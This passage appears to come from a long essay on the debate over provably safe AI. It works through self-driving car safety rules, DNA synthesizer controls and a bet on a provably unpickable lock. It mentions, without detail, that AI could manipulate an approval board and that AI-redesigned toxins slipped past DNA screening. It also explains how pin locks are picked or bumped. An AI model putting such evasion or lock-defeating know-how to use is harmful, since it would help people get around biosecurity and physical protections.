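This works because a small error in speed produces a small error in distance. Other road users are harder to predict. Suppose the car ahead is also moving at 20 m/s and may brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². After one second, it could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch of road, and after four seconds, anywhere in an 80-metre stretch. Ammann's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that proofs need complete data, but only where uncertainty grows slowly or the proof covers a short period.

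### What can be proved about a self-driving car

Dickson considers self-driving cars the best test of current methods, because they rely heavily on machine learning, lives are at stake, and companies have spent a great deal on them. He wrote in 2024 that they have nothing close to a formal guarantee against crashing. Even supporters of verification tend to claim less than such a guarantee. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a review of work on systems such as self-driving cars and drones, Fulton and Platzer say that formal verification rules out large classes of errors at the design stage and so reduces the amount of testing.

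In early 2025, Ammann listed autonomous vehicles, passenger aviation and railways as present or near-future applications of guaranteed safe AI, but she did not name a specific car. As of October 2026, neither side appears to have pointed to a production car with a proof covering both its camera-based recognition and its braking.

Aviation may come closer. A commenter under Dickson's essay cited a 2015 proof by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues about ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Another commenter read the paper and found that the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed that the aircraft respond correctly to commands and have no mechanical faults. Like the braking proof, this one is a real result about physical motion that depends on assumptions.

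For cars, the best-known set of formal rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to define the minimum that every self-driving car must satisfy and how to verify it. Their rule for following another car extends the braking formula to two vehicles. The minimum gap is:

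*d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)*

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a car closer than this must brake until it restores the gap or stops.

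The formula is exact, but its parameters are assumptions about brakes and roads. With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and B = 9 m/s², the gap is about 25 metres if the rear car can always brake at 6 m/s², and about 62 metres if it can only be relied on to brake at 3 m/s². The proof does not determine which braking rate to assume, so an engineer has to choose.

### Manheim's layers

David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, used RSS to answer people who say that provable safety is useless once the physical world is involved. He proposes building the guarantee up in layers:

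1. The car's computer runs on a verified kernel (the core of an operating system). Proofs rule out certain crashes and memory errors, and set a limit on how long each task can take.
2. The sensors have known failure rates, with error detection and spare units. This layer relies mainly on ordinary reliability engineering, supplemented by newer work that applies formal methods to perception.
3. The RSS rules define what it means to drive safely.
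4. A neural network does the driving, but a simple, provable gate blocks any command that would break the rules.

The result is a guarantee that the car will not cause a crash if the sensors work and other road users behave as the rules assume. Manheim says his claim is far narrower than the ones Dickson attacked, and that he would be adding proof to an already largely solved problem.

One commenter called Manheim's description of RSS a total misrepresentation. He said a road may be more slippery than the system estimates, the car may misread the road's layout, and an obstruction may force it off the marked lanes. Parts of his complaint were mistaken. He wrote that the rules never mention pedestrians, but another reader found them in the published rules, and Manheim pointed out that the original paper also covers them. Manheim also corrected his own statement that cars following the rules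 would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong, because he had meant "cause".

A pedestrian standing a metre from the lane can step into it in less time than the car takes to react. If the model allows every pedestrian to do this at any moment, it is impossible to prove that the car will avoid a collision unless it crawls past every pavement. RSS avoids this problem by assuming that pedestrians behave within reasonable limits and guaranteeing only that the car will not be at fault. That makes the proof feasible, but it moves part of the difficulty from the model to the specification, because most people want a safe car not to hit them, whoever is to blame.

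Fault is also hard to define. Another commenter asked who causes a crash when a car skids on oil that a lorry spilled, or on ice that the city could have salted. The rules have to settle such questions in advance by formula, without the judgement that courts apply after the event. The commenter also noted that the company has an interest in showing that accidents are somebody else's fault. Manheim answered that no system can prevent every harm it is involved in unless it also controls everyone else. He is right that responsibility has to be divided somehow, but this does not show that RSS divides it well.

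One reader also objected to the gate around the neural network, expecting it either to restrict the car so much that it drove badly or to let through actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that the rules mostly limit speed and distance, which are easy to check. That seems correct, but the gate relies on the perception system to locate other vehicles. If that system mistakes a white lorry for sky, the gate will correctly calculate the distance to some other object instead of the lorry.

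The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich focused on this weakness. He wrote that safety engineers know how to combine the failure rates of brakes and engines, but a perception system must also detect when an input is unlike anything in its training, and he believes nobody can guarantee that. He mentioned toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but thought his narrower claim still held. He added "modulo assumptions", a phrase Dietterich had suggested, to the post's title. Dietterich had also suggested measuring progress by how far researchers shrink the assumptions.

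### Short proofs and a backup controller

Ammann replies to Dickson that proofs over short periods can be enough, and gives the black-box simplex architecture as an example. It pairs an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, with a simple, conservative baseline controller. At each step, engineers check that the advanced controller keeps the system in a state from which the baseline controller could still recover, so they don't need to prove that the advanced controller is always safe.

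In the braking example, suppose a car drives at a steady 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and checks its position every half second, or every 10 metres. Its baseline controller only brakes. By the earlier calculation, the car can stop in time if the obstacle is at least 78 metres away. At 100 metres, two more steps would bring it to 80, so the neural network stays in control. At 90 metres, two more steps would bring it to 70, which is too close, so the network controls the car for only one more step. The baseline controller takes over at 80 metres and stops the car with 2 metres to spare.

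The check on the network covers only the next second and doesn't depend on how the network chose its commands. But the baseline controller needs about seven seconds to stop the car, and somebody still has to prove that it will succeed throughout that time. The design moves this long proof from a complicated controller to a simple one. Both controllers still rely on the same assumption about friction, so if the road is icy, the car switches to the baseline controller at 80 metres and crashes anyway.

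RSS has a similar structure. Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) reports that a car may issue only "cautious" commands, which keep it in a safe state, and that it has a default emergency policy for staying in or returning to such a state.

Ammann's reply to Dickson depends on the system having a safe state to fall back on, so it is strong for systems that can stop but considerably weaker for others. A car can usually stop, although stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is also risky. The Perseverance lander could not stop during its descent to wait for instructions, so its baseline controller would have had to land the craft by itself, which was the hard problem. Ammann acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far ahead engineers can verify that a policy is safe or recoverable.

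### Whether a guarantee needs a monitor

Ammann's other safeguard is the runtime monitor. Hatfield-Dodds thought it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee, but a driver who is certain that the braking formula is correct may still want to know whether the road is icy. Electricians likewise fit fuses to circuits they have designed correctly.

Still, the retort has some force when one asks how safe the whole system is. The total risk is at most the sum of two parts:

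*risk ≤ (chance of harm while the assumptions hold) + (chance that the assumptions fail and the monitor does not prevent harm)*

Suppose a proof limits the first part to one in a billion per journey, the car meets unexpected ice on one journey in 10,000, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of these cases in time. The second part is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the first, so making that limit ten times stricter would barely change the total. The figures for the ice and the monitor have to come from experience, so the overall result is an estimate, which is what Dickson said engineers really have. An advocate can answer that the calculation at least shows where the remaining risk lies.

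The monitor also has to detect the problem early enough for the car to respond. A car that measures friction from small wheel slips in normal driving can slow down before it needs to stop, whereas one that detects the ice only when it brakes for the lorry can no longer do much about it. The case for monitors is therefore strongest where assumptions fail gradually and visibly, and much weaker against an adversary who can choose the moment of failure.

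### Whether known physics is enough

Omohundro thinks physics can supply a sound model. In his comments on Dickson's essay, he cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electron volts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electron volts, so tyres and brakes are well inside the range.

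The commenter who offered to bet against this pointed out that some cosmic rays exceed that energy and that dark matter has no agreed explanation. Omohundro replied that such particles would be extremely difficult for an attacker to produce, and that dark matter has no measurable effect on devices on Earth. Omohundro's argument seems stronger.

The commenter's more damaging point was that engineers work from simplifications of the laws, rather than calculating the friction of a tyre from the Standard Model. They use one set of simplifications for friction, another for optical fibre and another for semiconductors, and each works only in its own area. Often they choose the simplification by measuring what happens at the larger scale, then build in extra strength to allow for whatever it leaves out.

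Another participant, who had worked on molecular simulation, thought the connection was stronger than this. Each step from particles to materials loses some accuracy, but physicists generally know what they are leaving out and can do a finer calculation to check. For decades, he said, the standard first-principles method for calculating a certain property of semiconductors was well known to give values that were too small, and researchers left them that way instead of adjusting the method to fit. This is good evidence of honest science, but a proof needs a guaranteed limit on the error, and here researchers learned of the error by comparing their results with experiments.

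Omohundro also observed that a proof does not have to simulate a system in detail. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on an ideal spring can swing, and proving this does not require following the weight's path. The braking proof uses the same kind of shortcut. Another commenter doubted that such shortcuts exist for large neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems would probably be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still constrain them and prove that the constraints hold.

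His best evidence for engineering models was the world's roughly five million bridges, which rarely fall down. Engineers design bridges using equations, tables of material strengths and design rules, and a proof assistant could check that a new design follows the rules. The commenter who had raised the point about friction answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could make it do so while following every rule. Omohundro accepted that current practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said that engineers would need formal models of the possible attacks as well.

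The discussion then turned to the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which a container ship brought down in 2024 after losing power. Omohundro asked what designs with guaranteed protection against such faults would be worth. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship would not lose power. He wrote that the problem is impossible to model at the level of basic physics and trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro answered that nobody can prevent all physical failures, but engineers can put accurate limits on their probability and design systems to contain the damage. For a ship's generator, as for a tyre on a wet road, those limits would have to come largely from measurement.

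## The DNA synthesizer that makes nothing harmful

A DNA synthesizer builds a strand of DNA base by base from a sequence on a computer. Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, but a terrorist could use it to recreate a virus whose genome is public. Both sides in the debate about provable safety repeatedly cite this machine, but they are often discussing different claims about it.

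### The wording of the two papers

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that under their proposal "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety". They did not say what the proof would be about. In the same sentence, they required AI for biochemical design to hold back any design that is not "provably safe for humans", which suggests a proof about what the molecule does to a body. But in a later section they listed the synthesizer, alongside military drones, as a sensitive device that should be governed by provable contracts, which are rules that secure hardware enforces. There the proof is about the machine, and the rule could be any that someone has been able to write down.

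The 2024 paper also supports both readings. Dalrymple and colleagues list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early projects, which they say need no complex specification or world model. Later they describe a "bioengineering agent" that checks whether a given sequence's "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". Its world model is the relationship between molecular structures and disease. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health. It must also accept sequences with beneficial uses, which rules out a machine that would pass by refusing every order.

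These passages contain three different claims. Let H be the set of all harmful sequences.

- *Harmlessness.* For any sequence that a customer submits, prove that it is not in H.
- *Sufficient condition.* Find a condition that a computer can check, and prove that no sequence meeting it is in H. The machine refuses everything else, including many harmless sequences.
- *Approved list.* Prove that the machine makes a sequence only if it is on a given list.

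The approved-list claim does not mention H, so proving it requires no biology. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show whether anything on the list is harmful.

### Proving an arbitrary sequence harmless

Dickson criticizes the example of the bioengineering agent. He points out that a DNA sequence can do harm in many ways, for example as the genome of a new virus or as DNA inserted into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He argues that even for viruses alone, precisely predicting how a new one will affect a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body over a period of years.

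He compares this with a 2022 simulation in which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign modelled 20 minutes in the life of a cell of about two billion atoms. They chose a "minimal cell", a bacterium with little more than the genes it needs to live, because a human cell would have been much harder to model. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one body for a year would take about a billion billion simulations of that length, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one and never affected each other.

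The simulation would also need starting data. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct its errors by hand. At the same level of detail, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the 2023 proposal would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not yet know what all human DNA does. He says about 40 per cent of RNA has no known function, and mentions a recent discovery of RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. He adds that a proof would require quantum chemistry.

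Cell modelling has advanced since 2022, but not in a way that answers either critic. The 20-minute simulation tracked molecules and reactions rather than the motion of every atom, and its reaction rates came largely from experiments. In 2025 the Illinois group described a simulation of the minimal cell's whole life cycle, about 100 minutes in which it grows, copies its DNA and divides. The result is impressive, but the minimal cell is one of the simplest that can live on its own, and simulating a human cell is still far beyond current methods.

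Other researchers build "virtual cells", neural networks trained on measurements of many real cells to predict how a cell will respond to a drug or to a gene that stops working. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders reported in *Nature Methods* that several such models predicted the effects of genetic changes no better than simple linear formulas. Newer models may do better, but a model's accuracy on measured cells puts no limit on its error for a DNA sequence unlike any in those cells.

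Dickson asks for more than a safety proof needs. Like the braking proof, a safety proof only has to rule out certain outcomes. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is harder to answer, because ruling out every harmful outcome requires knowing the ways harm can occur, and biologists are still discovering new ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against this sort of pessimism in general, reasoning that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. In this case, an AI that could design a new pathogen would have to know a great deal about what makes a pathogen work, and defenders could use the same knowledge. The argument seems right but incomplete. An attacker needs only one sequence that works and can try several, whereas the proof has to cover every sequence the machine accepts, so a model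 could be good enough for the attacker long before it was good enough for the proof.

The phrase "harmful applications" is also a problem because the same molecule can have good and bad uses. Doctors inject tiny amounts of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms. Analyzing the sequence alone cannot show which use a customer intends, so the world model would have to include the customer.

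### A condition that rules out viral infection

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a sufficient condition for ruling out one kind of harm, infection of a person by a virus, rather than a way to decide whether an arbitrary sequence is harmless. A virus has to get into a cell before it can multiply. Ammann would therefore pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the viral protein can get the virus into the cell. Each model would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect a human, whatever the rest of the body is like.

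This is a sound overapproximation, since it treats everything that can enter a cell as dangerous. It also takes far less computation than simulating a body. A coronavirus codes for roughly 30 proteins, and human cells carry about 3,000 kinds of surface protein, so there are about 90,000 pairs.

But the check has to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose the model never misses a dangerous pair but gives a false alarm for one harmless pair in 10,000. A harmless virus would then set off about nine false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, only about one harmless virus in 8,000 would pass. At one false alarm in 100,000 pairs, about 41 per cent would pass, and at one in a million, about 91 per cent.

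Showing that the model never misses a dangerous pair is also hard. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so the model would have to include sugars as well as proteins. HIV normally needs two cell-surface proteins, so testing one at a time could miss it. Biologists know about both cases and could extend the check to cover them, but a proof would also have to show that no virus uses a route nobody has found. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict how molecules of many kinds fit together, but they give a confidence score rather than a guaranteed limit on the error.

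Ammann admits that her condition would bar some helpful gene therapies. Many of these use the shell of a virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so they are meant to do what the check forbids. She also says that the ability to bind to human surface proteins is too broad a criterion on its own, because many useful drugs bind to them.

She therefore sketches a larger scheme, which she calls a "civilisational immune system". Software would tag every DNA fragment that has significant potential to help something enter a cell. Scientists would look for an antibody that neutralises each tagged protein, and synthesizers would refuse only the fragments for which they could not find one. Hospitals and clinics would be able to make the antibodies on demand, and a monitoring network would sequence genetic material from the environment to look for the tagged threats.

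This scheme would let more useful sequences through, but it changes what the guarantee means, because the machine would make some dangerous sequences on the assumption that doctors could deal with the consequences. Whether they could is a question about public health rather than proteins, since it depends on how quickly the network notices an outbreak and how fast clinics can produce antibodies. Ammann says the scheme is too hard for current capabilities. She offers it as an illustration and does not expect the details to convince everyone.

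### Harms that do not depend on viral entry

The larger difficulty with Ammann's condition is that it covers only viruses that infect people. She offers it specifically for those viruses, so this is not a mistake in her argument. But the 2024 specification covers anything that damages human health, and a specification for a synthesizer that makes "nothing harmful" would have to cover even more.

Toxins are one example. The cholera bacterium does its damage by releasing a toxin in the gut, without entering human cells. A check on viral proteins would not apply to it. One could add a check on toxins, but it would need its own model of how they act, and they act in many different ways.

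The check misses crop and animal diseases because it uses human proteins. The virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease hardly ever infects people, yet an outbreak can devastate a country's farms. Extending the check to cattle would require a catalogue of their surface proteins, and every other species that people depend on would need its own. Even that would not work for plants. Their cells have walls, and plant viruses usually get in through wounds or with the help of insects, so the absence of a matching surface protein does little to show that a virus is harmless.

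Ecological harm need not involve disease. People brought the cane toad to Australia in 1935 to eat beetles, and it spread across much of the country and poisoned native predators that tried to eat it. The damage came from releasing a healthy animal where it had few enemies, not from anything inherently harmful in its genome. A world model for such harms would have to describe ecosystems, and whether a given organism counted as harmful would depend on where somebody released it.

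Mirror-image organisms show how late people can recognise a harm. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms, mirrored like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of DNA and almost exclusively one form of the amino acids in its proteins. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and several researchers had hoped to build a mirror-image bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that this could be catastrophic, because immune systems recognise invaders partly by their shape and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and its natural predators might be unable to digest it. Some of the signatories had worked towards making such organisms. The group thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade.

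A mirror bacterium would pass Ammann's check, since it is not a virus and does not need to enter human cells. A specification written in terms of DNA sequences might also miss it, because a sequence doesn't record which mirror-image form the molecule takes. A specification written in early 2024 could have had this specification gap even if it covered every danger its writers had listed.

An advocate can keep adding conditions as people discover new harms, but each one also excludes some useful work. If ten independent conditions each allowed 70 per cent of useful sequences, only about 3 per cent would pass all ten.

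### A machine that makes only approved sequences

Replying to Hatfield-Dodds in the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro wrote, "We certainly weren't proposing some kind of automatic system" to determine which sequences are safe. He and Tegmark had assumed a whitelist of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board. The task was to stop a rogue AI from making anything not on the list.

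He had already said much the same to Dickson. He agreed that AI cannot yet tell whether a sequence is harmful, but thought this was a reason for more caution and that whoever makes the system should have to show it is safe. He wrote that anyone can buy a synthesizer for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it will make, even though the smallpox genome is public. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already need a committee's approval for risky work. He wanted at least as much control over machines sold on the open market.

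This proposal is reasonable but narrower than what the papers describe. The 2023 paper does not mention a list of approved sequences, and the bioengineering agent in the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, is an automatic system for judging sequences. It was reasonable for Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson to take the wording literally.

In the whitelist machine, the board would sign each approved sequence with a secret cryptographic key, and a secure chip would check the signature with a matching public key before the synthesizer starts. The proof would have to show, roughly, that the chip's program never starts the machine without a valid signature and that nobody can forge one without the secret key. The first part is ordinary software verification. The second relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The chip must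 also resist physical tampering, which is a separate problem.

Phones already work in a similar way when they run only apps with a valid signature. The signature shows that the manufacturer approved the app and is good evidence that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the app is harmless.

Even this narrow claim has a model gap. Suppose a synthesizer adds each base correctly 99.5 per cent of the time. Only about 37 per cent of its attempts at a 200-base strand will be fully correct, because 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The rest contain errors or stop short, so the machine constantly makes sequences that nobody approved. One could prove that the controller *attempts* only approved sequences, which is probably good enough, since a random error is very unlikely to turn a harmless strand into a dangerous one. But that argument relies on a biological estimate, and the whitelist was supposed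 to keep biology out of the proof.

The much larger harm is to research. DNA has four bases, so there are 4²⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, possible sequences of 200 bases, and many genes are several times longer. If a board had approved a million sequences every second since the Big Bang, its list would now contain about 4 × 10²³, a negligible share of the total. Most of the rest are useless, but nobody knows in advance which ones are useful. Scientists order synthetic DNA largely to try new sequences, and each of these would have to wait for the board's approval.

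The board could save time by approving whole classes at once. For example, it might allow any stretch of the baker's yeast genome, which would add about 12 million sequences of 200 bases. But then it needs a reason to think that everything in the class is harmless, which amounts to a sufficient condition like Ammann's. The more the board relies on general rules to keep up with demand, the more it has to solve the biological problem that the whitelist was meant to avoid.

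The board's judgement is also not a proof. Before December 2024, a board might well have approved early work towards a mirror-image bacterium, because leading experts were doing such work openly. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that AI may be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and that giving small groups too much power makes them targets. They were writing about control of nuclear weapons and similar facilities, but the warning also applies to a board that decides what DNA the world may make. They suggest that contracts about contracts could set the voting procedure in advance. This would stop one corrupt member from approving a sequence alone, but it would not help if a clever AI persuaded the majority.

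A whitelist is still much safer than a general judgement of harm in one respect, because the machine rejects any sequence that nobody has considered. Attackers who want a known pathogen, or something entirely new, would have to get it past the board or find another machine. That protection could be worth the delay for the most dangerous kinds of equipment, but a whitelist seems much less attractive as a rule for all synthetic DNA.

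### Limits on what toxicity prediction can prove

The 2024 specification also mentions toxic chemicals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the molecules the research finds may be. The three claims apply here too. It is easy to check a chemical against an approved list, but the same gaps in biological knowledge make it hard to prove an arbitrary molecule harmless.

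Small changes in a molecule can greatly change its toxicity. Methanol has one fewer carbon atom than ethanol, the alcohol in wine, but it can blind or kill at doses at which ethanol only makes people drunk. Toxicity software usually learns from compounds that scientists have already tested, and it works best on similar ones. But similarity to a safe compound doesn't prove that a new compound is safe, because a small difference between them may make the new one toxic.

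Statistics can provide a real guarantee under the right conditions. Suppose a program has predicted the toxicity of 999 compounds that scientists then tested, and one more compound is drawn from the same source. Each of the 1,000 compounds is equally likely to have the largest error, the second largest and so on, so the chance that the new compound's error is among the 50 largest is exactly 5 per cent if there are no ties. Statisticians call methods based on this reasoning conformal prediction. The argument requires no knowledge of chemistry and holds however poor the program is, but a poor program's large errors will make the resulting bound too loose to be useful.

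The guarantee is an average over compounds drawn in the same way. It gives no limit for a particular molecule, and it fails if an AI searches for molecules that the program wrongly classifies as safe, because these are not drawn in the same way as the other 999. An AI could do this without meaning any harm, because a search for an effective drug with low predicted toxicity will tend to favour molecules whose toxicity the program underestimates.

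Drug regulators have a more conservative method for impurities that may damage DNA. Under the international guideline ICH M7, a medicine may generally expose a patient to up to 1.5 micrograms a day of such an impurity over a lifetime, even if nobody has tested whether it causes cancer. Regulators derived the limit from animal data on many other compounds and aimed to keep the added lifetime risk of cancer below about 1 in 100,000. The limit resembles Ammann's condition because it allows people to act safely without knowing exactly what a substance does. But the guideline excludes a few chemical families, including many nitrosamines, because they are potent enough to exceed that risk even at the permitted dose. The limit also covers only cancer risk from very small doses.

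Toxicologists can bound some harms at some doses, for molecules similar to those they know. Effects that nobody has looked for are much harder to bound. Thalidomide went on sale in the 1950s as a sedative that seemed remarkably safe. Doctors discovered only later that it caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy.

### How companies screen DNA orders now

Companies that sell synthetic DNA already try to catch dangerous orders, but they do not prove that the orders they fill are safe. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, most of them belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check whether an order could be dangerous and whether the customer seems suspicious. Membership is voluntary, and the rules differ between countries.

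The order check is roughly the opposite of Omohundro's whitelist. Software compares each order with known sequences of concern, and the company makes whatever does not match. This lets new research go ahead without delay, but it also lets through dangerous sequences that nobody has listed. The software can't look only for exact copies, since natural strains of the same virus differ, so somebody has to decide how similar a sequence must be to count as a match.

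Transformer also reports that typical screening produces many false positives. This is hard to avoid when dangerous orders are rare. If one order in a million is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, experts must review about 10,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one.

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that several screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins and other proteins of concern. After the developers updated their software, it caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers estimated by computer which versions would work and did not make the proteins. The result shows that testing can improve screening quickly, but the 97 per cent rate was measured on one set of designs and does not guarantee the same performance against designs from the next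 tool.

In a security study in early 2026, researchers formally analysed the communication protocols of SecureDNA, a system that screens DNA orders while keeping them confidential, and found structural weaknesses in how the protocols tied their messages together. They proposed corrections and verified them, and version 1.1.0 of the software includes a fix. They concluded that a secure system needs formal specifications and careful engineering as well as sound cryptography. This supports Omohundro's view that formal methods can make the controls around a synthesizer more reliable, but it does not show whether the system's list of dangerous sequences is complete.

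Some of the most prominent proposals for stronger controls do not rely on proof. Christine Wormuth, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed an open letter asking US policymakers to require screening. She argues that obtaining synthetic DNA is a critical step for an attacker, and that AI now outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory skills. A mandate would make it harder for customers to go to a company that does not use screening software, though it would not improve the software itself.

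David Baker and George Church, two leading figures in biotechnology, called in *Science* for companies to log every sequence they make as well as screen it, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). Investigators could decrypt the records if a new biological threat appeared, and that prospect might deter misuse. A log would not stop the first attack, but it would still be useful if nobody had foreseen the harm, because investigators would decide what to look for afterwards.

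## The mechanical lock that cannot be picked

A door lock is much easier to model than a virus or a busy road because it has a few metal parts, no software and a design that locksmiths have long understood. Goldhaber and Omohundro therefore included a "provably unpickable mechanical lock" in the list of useful projects in *Provably Safe AI*. They suggested simulating locks and the ways of picking them, then verifying human designs and having AI generate new ones. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that nobody would attempt this, or that the attempt would fail at design, at manufacture or when someone tried to pick the lock, and he offered to bet on it.

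### The terms of the bet

Omohundro declined, saying that he wasn't into betting and that he had claimed only that such projects should happen. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified design, with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and at least three consistent physical copies.
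- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try them, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- The design must allow at least a thousand distinct keys, and lock pickers must be able to study it in advance. Hatfield-Dodds argued that a secret design would show only that secret locks are harder to attack.
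- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if no expert makes a credible attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity.
- Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, settles disputes. He said he didn't know the field well and would probably defer to a majority vote of his colleagues.

Goldhaber questioned the requirement for three copies, arguing that even a single prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock that can be made only once is not practical, and that a contest needs spares in case someone bends a part. Goldhaber agreed.

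Leaving aside the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, about 9 per cent. In a later comment, he told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI progress alone might achieve. The two men's forecasts may now be close, even if they still disagree about what is possible. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have announced a verified design, and less than three months remain before the first deadline.

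### What a proof about a lock has to include

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", meaning a small question whose answer could help settle the larger disagreement. Goldhaber agreed, but only for "many parts of the agenda". The lock is an attractive test because neither side can blame a failure on the complexity of human bodies or human society.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the property people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality, and says that each step from one to the next is difficult. The lock still involves all of these difficult steps. The property people want is that only the right key opens it. To prove anything like that, an engineer needs a definition of picking, an attacker model (what tools, knowledge and time the attacker has) and a physical model of the metal parts.

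Most front doors have a pin tumbler lock, in which spring-loaded pins stop a cylinder from turning. Each pin is cut in two, and the right key lifts every cut exactly to the edge of the cylinder. 99% Invisible, a design podcast, explains that a picker needs two tools, a tension wrench to apply a turning force and a pick to work on the pins. Small manufacturing errors always leave the holes slightly out of line, so the turning force jams one pin before the others. The picker lifts that pin until it sets, then looks for the next one that jams. With five pins and six possible heights, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible keys, but someone who can solve the pins separately needs at most 5 × 6 = 30 trials.

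In a model with perfectly aligned holes, all the pins would jam together, and one could prove that this attack never works. The proof would be correct for the model but useless for real locks. Adding realistic errors to the model would fix this, but if the model included only shapes and positions, it would still leave out attacks that use momentum. Omohundro mentions the bump key, a key with every cut filed down, which a burglar inserts and taps with a mallet. The blow makes the upper halves of the pins jump, and for an instant the cylinder can turn.

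Omohundro's solution separates the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so an attacker can't learn anything about the right key by touching the accessible part. Makers have tried similar ideas without a formal proof. Hackaday's *Making a Unpickable Lock* (2020) describes a lock that fixes all the pins in place before it tests them, which should stop the picker from finding out which ones are right. The maker had to remake many parts several times, struggled to make the mechanism reliable, and said the lock was not commercially viable. These difficulties make the requirement for three consistent copies look fairly demanding.

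A newer lock from the YouTube channel Works By Design went further. Turning the key moves the whole internal mechanism behind a solid barrier, out of reach of any tools, according to *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026). A picker called Georgia Jim opened it the following month, as Freezenet's *Works By Design 'Unpickable' Lock Picked By Georgia Jim* reports. Omohundro wants proof because informal arguments miss things, so this does not refute him. But a formal proof starts from somebody's description of the lock, and a designer who overlooks a way in may leave it out of the description too.

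### The adjustable electronic key

One commenter asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. Omohundro answered that every formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, and that it would be great to have locks that provably resist such a device.

In an ordinary lock, the device's sensors could detect which pins are jammed, so it would need only about 30 trials. Omohundro's separation would prevent this, but the device could still adjust its cuts to try every key in turn. Once it has the same shape as the right key, a purely mechanical lock cannot distinguish the two. Therefore, no lock that opens for its own key can be proved secure against this device if the attacker has unlimited time.

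The definition could exclude the device by treating it as a key rather than a pick. The theorem might then be true, but a burglar who owned one could still get in. A more useful specification would limit the number of tries:

*If the lock has N equally likely keys and the attacker can learn only whether each try succeeds, the chance of opening it within q tries is at most q/N.*

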